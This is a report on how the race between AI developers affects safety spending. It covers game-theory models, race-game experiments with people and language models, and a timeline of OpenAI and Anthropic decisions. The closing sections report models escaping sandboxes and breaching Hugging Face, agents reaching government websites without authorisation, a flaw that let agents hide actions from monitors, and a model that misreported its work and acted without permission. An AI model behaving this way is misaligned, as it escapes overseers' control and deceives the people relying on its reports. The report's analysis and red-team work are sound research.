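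Racing leaves both developers worse off. With V and D at $100 billion, each can expect $12.5 billion from racing. If both spent almost nothing on speed, each would still win half the time, with hardly any risk, and could expect nearly $50 billion. But neither can achieve this alone, because a rival that spent slightly more on speed would almost certainly win. They would need a limit that binds every developer at once.

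### Which assumptions matter?

Extra money doesn't reduce the risk in this model because risk depends on the share of spending that goes to safety. If every dollar of safety work instead reduced the risk by the same amount, richer developers would be safer. Suppose that, with budgets of $100 billion each and V = D, the developers again spend $75 billion each on safety and face a 25% risk. If their budgets grow to $120 billion, competition still distorts the split and they still spend a quarter on speed, but they now spend $90 billion each on safety and the risk falls to 10%. The version based on share suits work such as monitoring, which has to grow with the number of agents, and the version based on total dollars suits tests of a finished model.

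The model also assumes that the winner takes everything. If the loser received a quarter of the prize, the developers would spend 14% on speed instead of 25%. The model values speed only for winning the race, although customers and patients also gain from getting better models sooner. A common rule that counted those benefits too would allow some speed.

Finally, each developer knows that its own speed adds to the danger. A developer that believed its rival alone determined whether the catastrophe happened would ignore D and spend its whole budget on speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) builds a theory on a similar idea. If every developer bears the same loss from a catastrophe no matter who deploys first, the loss cancels out when a developer compares deploying with waiting. A bigger catastrophe then doesn't deter anyone, and it widens the range of conditions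 in which developers deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that the race is already under way and the rival accelerates by default. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose beforehand whether to cooperate, and cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The disagreement is mostly about whether one developer's restraint reduces the danger. Restraint probably helps when two or three developers are far ahead of everyone else and watch each other closely, but it helps much less when several others are a few months behind.

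### Winning by skimping on safety

The best-known formal model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report that became a journal article in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

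A team can therefore make up for weaker skills by taking less care. How far it will go depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, e. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind if another team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers that as bad as a disaster. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2, so that differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as safety:

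| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the top row, the risk is 1 − μ/(e·n), where μ is the importance of skill, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. With five teams and μ initially twice e, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Raising μ also lowers the risk, since a team gains little from cutting corners if skill decides the race.

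The model doesn't include a budget, so money would matter only if it changed one of these quantities. A trillion-dollar valuation plausibly raises enmity, because losing matters more to a developer that expects to win so much.

The table also suggests that teams behave more safely when they know less about each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion, mainly because it treats timing differently. In the earlier model, teams choose their safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close can only make them take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh let two developers change speed at any moment, so each can respond if the other speeds up, and the prospect of that response can deter both from speeding up. Real developers release models every few months and react to each other's releases, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better.

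### When would two developers slow down by themselves?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each developer chooses how fast to advance its capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the leading developer's capability is above the safety level, and it would end both developers' profits for good. A developer's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

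The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster would strike if both raced:

| Hazard | General condition | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Pacing can't last |
| Middle | Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| High | Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing is possible; permanent racing is not |

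The middle row is the troubling one because racing persists once it starts, even though both developers would be better off keeping pace with safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the hazard is 0.9, two developers that keep pace with safety each get a value of 0.400 per unit of initial profit, 16% more than the 0.345 they get if they race. But if a leader slows down and its rival never does, the leader gets only 0.340, slightly less than it gets by racing.

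The middle range is (1 − g)β wide. If a rival's progress did not reduce a developer's profits, β would be zero and the range would vanish. Stronger competition for the same customers widens the range and makes the outcome depend more on what each developer expects the other to do.

More money can make pacing easier or harder. If it speeds up safety research, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9, the two limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing becomes possible at much lower levels of danger. But if danger grows steadily with distance above the safety level, racing can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. If bigger markets reward capability more, α rises, which raises both limits.

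Two developers can both keep to the safe speed if each threatens to race forever once it sees the other break it. This threat works less well when they hide their strongest models, because a developer can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing breaks down if the delay between building a model and revealing it exceeds a certain maximum.

### Gan's model of the race

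*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the same tension. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three developers as they progress from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses x, the share of its compute that goes to capability research. A fixed share s goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. In the main case s is 5%, close to the estimated 4% of its total compute that Anthropic used for safety in the first half of 2026.

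| Quantity | Equation | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute, K | K = K₀·e^(gt) | Doubles every six months |
| Capability, F | dF/dt = φ(F)·(xK)^½ | F runs from 0 to 1, and φ(F) rises tenfold along the way |
| Safety knowledge, S | dS/dt = σ·y(s) | σ = 0.086 a month; y(s) = ½ + ½·√(s/0.05) |
| Hazard, λ | λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S) | h and k rise with capability |
| Chance of catastrophe, P | P = 1 − e^(−H) | H is the hazard added up over the whole period |

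Capability grows faster as models improve, because better models help with research. But because of the exponent ½, a developer needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. In the equation for hazard, h(F) is the danger of having a model of a given capability, and k(F)·dF/dt is the danger of moving quickly to a new one that nobody understands yet. Safety knowledge reduces both. One year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later stage by 64%.

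Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new capability arrives, but it also leaves the developer exposed to hazard for longer at each stage. Gan defines the "value of a month" as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure, and they would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

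### The contest and the shared hazard

Gan distinguishes two reasons why developers go too fast. The first is that they compete for commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning against a rival by e^κ, where κ = 0.075, so a developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. The second is that a catastrophe would destroy all three developers' businesses, but each counts only its own loss, which is a third of the damage to the industry.

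A developer accepts another month of delay only if it gains more from the delay than it loses. The industry as a whole loses only r, a discount rate of 0.25% a month. A developer that counts a third of the hazard needs three times as much, or 0.75%, to justify the delay. Competition for the prize adds κ·(N − 1)·π, where N is the number of developers and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three developers and π = 0.5, this addition is 7.5%.

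| | Racing | Shared hazard only | Common rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required value of a month | 8.3% | 0.75% | 0.25% |
| Capability research, share of compute | 50% | 0.33% | 0.06% |
| Length of the period | 18 months | 55 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 12% | 6% |

The contest and the shared hazard multiply each other, so the share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on which is removed first. When Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. When Gan removes the shared hazard first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the contest's two shares is 65%.

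The common rule is close to a stop. Developers get through the period in 69 months on 0.06% of their compute only because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which gives them nearly 3,000 times as much by the end. A rule that capped the delay at 12 months would leave the risk at 47%. If just one developer slowed to the common-rule level, its rivals would cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the risk would be 57%. Gan also uses the model to argue that the White House Accord of September 2026, which leaves each company free to choose its speed, won't slow the race.

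Raising safety spending without limiting speed achieves much less than a common rule:

| Safety share of compute, all developers | Capability research when racing | Catastrophe, racing | Catastrophe, common rule on speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Multiplying the safety share by five lowers the risk by 21 percentage points if developers race. The common rule alone lowers it by 69 points, and adding the higher safety share brings it down to 4.1%. The higher share achieves less than the rule partly because developers respond to safer conditions by racing harder. They respond to more productive safety research in the same way. If it produced 25% more knowledge a month, the risk at the original speed would fall from 75% to 63%, but developers would speed up and bring it back to 66%.

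This matters for policies that make safety work cheaper. Gan cites *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a 2023 working paper by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager on compute prices and safety subsidies. A safety subsidy reduces risk in the two-developer model without changing the split between speed and safety, but in Gan's model developers would respond by racing faster, which would offset part of the benefit.

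### How far can Gan's numbers be trusted?

Gan took two of the model's inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing developers would put 50% of compute into capability research. The model therefore provides no evidence that a race would last 18 months or probably end in catastrophe. Its results are the differences between racing and a common rule, given those inputs.

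The direction of the results stays the same under many changes to the inputs, but their size doesn't. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest explains 44% of the gap on average instead of 65%. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes developers choose the assumed 50%. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are between 5% and 10%. Those estimates don't assume such a rapid takeoff, so they aren't directly comparable, but a reader who shares the researchers' view has little reason to rely on the main case.

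Gan also leaves customers' payments out of the developers' payoff. In the racing case with a 25% safety share, developers put the other 75% of compute into capability research, leaving none to serve customers. OpenAI and Anthropic could not pay their compute bills that way. Including revenue would slow the race somewhat, since chips can't train models while they serve customers, but it would also reward the developer whose better model attracts more customers.

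Extra money was useless in the two-developer model because the model rests on the assumption that safety knowledge grows with the share of compute spent on safety, not with the amount. Under this assumption, a developer that gets eight times the compute and still spends 5% of it on safety learns no faster than before. The assumption is too pessimistic for problems that AI agents can work on in parallel, as they did in Anthropic's study of weak supervisors. It may be about right for problems that depend on human insight or on years of experience with deployed models.

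### Does the number of developers matter?

Extending the two-developer model to n developers changes the share spent on speed to (n − 1)/n · V/(V + D). At equal spending, each developer already has a chance of 1/n, so the rest of the prize, (n − 1)/n, is what it can still take from others. That part grows with every rival:

| Developers | V = D | V = 9D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25% | 45% |
| 3 | 33% | 60% |
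| 5 | 40% | 72% |

Gan's model gives a similar pattern. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. When there are four or five, they put all the compute left over from safety into capability research. If each developer adds a fixed danger of its own, the share spent on research can fall as developers join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

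Adding competitors can sometimes make disaster less likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks that strong teams have less need to take. With five teams instead of two, the winner is less likely to be weak. If capability matters much more than safety (μ = 6) and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

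Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic if it arrives. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Firms can expect to gain from reaching AGI when the market is below that size, but above it they race even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI.

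So extra money makes the arrival of AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on which side of the cut-off the industry is on. This result comes closest to answering whether rich developers are safer, and the answer depends on the market they compete in. No one has measured which side today's industry is on.

Competition can also disappear without any developer leaving the market. In a scenario Gan considers, every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. Each developer's research would then advance all of them together, so nobody could get ahead and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

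### What do people do in a race game?

In formal models, developers calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people play such a race for money. They recruited 471 people online and analysed data from 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also earned more points. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. However, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner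 chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The expected points for a player in a nine-round game show the temptation:

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both players always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

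At the higher risk levels, two players who always choose Unsafe do badly. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a careful rival breaks the tie and wins the whole prize at little risk. Each player therefore has a reason to choose Unsafe once and to expect the other to do the same.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time both in the group with a maximum risk of 60% and in the group with a maximum risk of 90%. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90%, but the standardised difference was −0.03, which is practically zero. People's willingness to gamble, measured before the game, didn't predict their choices either.

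The researchers then added the 10% group, in which people chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The standardised difference from the other groups was about a third and barely statistically significant. The comparison is also weak because the mix of nationalities differed between groups. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

The clearest finding, from exploratory analysis, was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. If a player at an average position in the race had just played Safe and would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next, that chance rose to about 65% when the opponent had just played Unsafe.

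The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of an Unsafe choice to about 57%. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) in one version of the full analysis and not significant (p = 0.113) in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being further behind was associated with a slightly lower chance of an Unsafe choice.

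Every participant in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show that competition makes people less careful. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the formal models mostly cover disasters that hurt everyone. The experiment does suggest that carelessness spreads. If developers copy each other in the same way, one that visibly cuts its safety testing could lead others to do the same, even if the danger and the prize don't change.

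### What do language models do in the same game?

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, with 60 records of play for each. Over the first five rounds they chose Unsafe at very different rates:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
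| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Choices varied widely among the human participants, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour.

Instructions mattered far more than the state of the race. In five of the seven models, changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. Position in the race had no consistent effect. With no such description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurred because a player that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be in the lead.

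Another 180 races had three, four or five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. The formal models predict that this rate rises steadily with the number of players, but it didn't for either GPT model. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these races don't isolate the effect of more competitors.

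Some models may not have followed the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. These results are better evidence of how sensitive models are to their instructions than of how companies behave. Still, as developers hand more research decisions to AI agents, their instructions about risk could matter as much as the competition they face.

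### Could safety attract customers?

Some safety work helps developers win customers, who want agents that stay within their permissions. The formal models above leave out this benefit and treat safety as a cost that does nothing to win the race.

The two-developer model can include this. Let a dollar of safety work improve a developer's chance of winning by some fraction of what a dollar of speed does. The share of the budget spent on speed then falls:

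| Commercial value of a safety dollar, relative to a speed dollar | V = D | V = 9D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 45% |
| 10% | 17% | 39% |
| 25% | 0% | 27% |

Even a modest commercial return makes a large difference when the prize is no bigger than the loss. Developers still put over a quarter of their budgets into speed when the prize is nine times the loss.

Research that customers can't see, such as work on how a future model might deceive its testers, earns developers almost no revenue. Competition for customers could therefore increase total safety spending while shifting it towards problems that customers notice.

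### Can one rich leader afford caution?

A developer that is far ahead can slow down without losing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows where the others stand, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, while a leader ahead by 1 takes no risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may pause while its rival catches up if it expects the rival to also slow down once they are level.

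But both results hold only if a developer has a large lead or a rival that cooperates. Anthropic has enough cash to survive several delayed launches, but that doesn't give it a technical lead big enough to keep its position through them. In November 2026 investors still valued OpenAI nearly as highly as Anthropic, so they apparently didn't think either had won.

Money without a technical lead has a more limited effect. Suppose that in the two-developer model one developer has $300 billion and the other $100 billion, with V = D. Both then spend $50 billion on speed, which is 17% of the rich developer's budget and half of the poor one's. The chance of catastrophe is still 25%, the same as with equal budgets, even though the rich developer does five-sixths of all the safety work and so looks far more responsible than its rival.

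Even that result assumes that the rich developer's safety work also protects the public from its rival's models. This is true of a method that the rich developer publishes and the rival adopts, but not of tests that the rich developer runs on its own models. If the safety work consists of such tests, the poorer developer, which spends half its budget on speed, becomes the more likely source of a disaster.

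## What have developers done when safety and speed conflicted?

Formal models explain why a developer might cut corners, but finding out whether it did requires looking at its conduct. The table lists the best-documented choices developers made between speed and caution from April 2025 to October 2026.

| Date | Decision | What rivals were doing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 (reported) | OpenAI cuts safety testing from months to days | Google, Meta and xAI are catching up |
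| July 2025 | OpenAI postpones a free, downloadable model | Meta and Chinese developers already offer such models |
| December 2025 | OpenAI declares a "code red" | Google has just released Gemini 3 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | No rival has made a firmer promise |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Anthropic and Meta disclose similar incidents |
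| September 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra at about the same time |
| September–October 2026 | OpenAI pauses training for 11 days and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic leads with Opus 5.5 |
| October 2026 | Moonshot removes hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training | American developers sell stronger models |

### Safety tests cut from months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers for safety testing from months to days, a finding repeated in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester said that OpenAI should have become more careful as its models improved. OpenAI had raised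 $40 billion the month before, so a lack of money was not the obstacle.

Testers would have to work 26 times as fast to cover in one week what they once covered in 26. Automation can provide some of that speed, because software can ask a model thousands of questions in an afternoon. A model that differs little from its predecessor also needs less testing. But some tests can't be hurried. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models help people with dangerous biology. It found the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. A fast release schedule can therefore make a slow test much less useful, even to a developer willing to pay for it.

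The Financial Times report is the most direct evidence that speed took priority over safety, because it concerns safety work itself. It relies on accounts from people involved, and OpenAI has published no record of testing hours that would confirm or refute them.

Three months later, in July 2025, Altman indefinitely postponed the release of an OpenAI model that anyone would be able to download and modify. OpenAI had already postponed it once, and Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reported that the new delay was for more safety checks. Altman's reason was that OpenAI could not take the model back once it was out. When a model runs on a developer's own servers, the developer can correct a fault after launch, so it has less reason to find every fault first. The delay also cost OpenAI little money, because it was giving the model away and released it that August.

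### The "code red"

On 1 December 2025, soon after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, telling them it was a critical time for ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) noted that Google had used the same phrase three years earlier, when ChatGPT threatened its search business. Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The Decoder's *Altman memo* reported that OpenAI also planned to launch a new reasoning model as early as the following week.

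In an interview at a Fortune event, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, described the alarm as a standard way for a business to focus its staff. That description is partly fair, because none of the projects that Altman reportedly delayed was a safety project, and postponing autonomous agents may even have reduced some risks for a while. But the episode shows how quickly a rival's release can change a developer's priorities, since OpenAI gave up advertising revenue within weeks to defend its main product. Bringing a launch forward also leaves less time to test the model unless testing is already finished, and OpenAI did not disclose whether it was.

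### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the capabilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards they require. The revised framework allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a model with such a capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them adds little to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

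The last condition allows a large retreat. If OpenAI's filters blocked 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon and a rival's blocked 50%, OpenAI could lower its figure to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI would judge whether that condition was met. The argument for the clause is that someone who wants to build a weapon would use the rival's model anyway, so OpenAI's stricter filter would inconvenience honest customers without stopping anybody. That argument is strong for misuse, where one poorly protected model can undo everyone else's precautions, but much weaker for a model that escapes its developer's control, because each uncontrolled model adds to the danger.

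In the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

Anthropic's policy had contained a similar escape clause, which allowed the company to revise its main commitments if other developers did not adopt comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

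Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), introduced in September 2023, called for a matching set of safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that promise.

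Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had found the capability levels hard to apply, because its models passed quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge but it wasn't clear that they were dangerous. Second, governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and economic growth, and federal action on safety had barely begun. Third, one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards required at the highest levels. Anthropic's example was a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers. The research organisation RAND considers that standard currently unattainable and says meeting it will probably require help from national security agencies.

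Anthropic has cited competition as a reason for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In the current edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem in which, if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

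Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen. It revised the policy to prepare for a future conflict, so there is no known model that the old policy would have blocked and the new one allowed. The revision shows how Anthropic expects competition to affect it, but it doesn't show that competition has already led Anthropic to release something dangerous.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on its competitors:

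| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
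| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first two commitments cover a comfortable lead and a race among careful developers, but not a close race with one careless competitor, where competition is most likely to weaken safety. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, though it has not promised to.

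The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. A model would qualify if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI had plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of the second test, better methods and more compute together multiply effective computing power by 9 in a normal year, and would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year at double the pace.

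Anthropic kept its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons and added new duties. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, requires outside review of these reports in some cases, and publicly grades itself against a list of safety goals. These duties help outsiders find out what Anthropic does, but they do not require it to stop.

Some critics concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported the view that commitments by AI developers were now worth nothing, and asked why anyone else should make one if Anthropic couldn't. The point has some force because other developers had followed Anthropic before and could copy a retreat as easily. By Anthropic's own account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first RSP.

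Anthropic did all this in the same month as a funding round that more than doubled its valuation, so even with more money it was unwilling to promise unilateral restraint.

### Opus 5.5 and the call to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei published an essay urging a slower pace of AI development. The following month, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that overlapping releases were inherent to staying at the frontier.

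The timing of the release proves little about Amodei's sincerity, although it looks hypocritical. Anthropic would have trained and tested the model for months before the essay appeared. Amodei also wanted the whole industry to slow down, and someone can consistently favour that while refusing to slow down alone. The release does show how Anthropic behaves without an industry-wide limit, since it chose to take the lead when it was in a position to wait.

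That lead soon gave Anthropic a chance to slow down without losing much ground to competitors. At the end of September, thezvi proposed in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic release no stronger model until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. By mid-November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. If either company held back in response to the other, it did so for less than two months.

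### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's first pause came after two models it was testing escaped their isolated environment in July 2026, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a model at this level, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

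OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Other work with Astra was still paused on 18 August, until engineers could move it to more secure systems. They moved safety and alignment work first, so capability research was delayed more.

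OpenAI did not give a dollar figure for what it called "great cost and delays", but it disclosed that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. Detectors examine a model's internal activity as it writes each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to stop the run if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

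The 20% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6% safety share because they are percentages of different totals. OpenAI has not published how much of its research compute goes to monitored activity. If it were 30%, monitoring would require additional compute equal to about 6% of the research total, roughly the same share as all the safety work Anthropic counted. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicted that the cost would reduce profit margins, since OpenAI had said it would not pass the cost directly to customers.

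Monitors may not catch everything, even with extra compute. They depend partly on the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning can misrepresent the model's aims. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged the risk and said the company had designed its training to reduce it.

The August measures are good evidence that a developer will make a real sacrifice for safety while competing with rivals. They also imply that OpenAI's earlier requirements were inadequate. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. Competition may have led OpenAI to put off the expense, or it may have failed to foresee the danger, as a company without rivals could also have done.

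### The second pause

The new safeguards failed within weeks. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and on 20 September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so repairing it also protected other companies.

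OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, this time without live internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards.

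Nobody has published the cost of the 11-day pause, but OpenAI's forecasts can be used to estimate an upper limit. The company expected to take in $35 billion in 2026 and burn another $45 billion, which means spending about $80 billion that year. If compute accounted for 77% of that, as in its five-year plan, 11 days of all its compute cost about $1.9 billion. The pause idled only part of that compute, since OpenAI kept serving customers. The full $1.9 billion is only 0.15% of the company's $1.25 trillion valuation.

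Idle chips are therefore a minor expense for a company of this size, and 11 days is too short a time to lose many customers.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Astra was not among the models whose training OpenAI had paused. In alignment tests, it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

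OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Customers value an agent that gets past obstacles, but an agent trained to do that may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. More money for testing would not by itself have removed this conflict between safety and commercial success, because the conflict lay in the model's own behaviour.

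Public pressure was intense that week. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to halt the development of ChatGPT, and Coxon had issued a warning on leaving Anthropic only weeks earlier. A developer under that pressure might have shelved a flawed model to protect its reputation, regardless of how dangerous it thought the model was.

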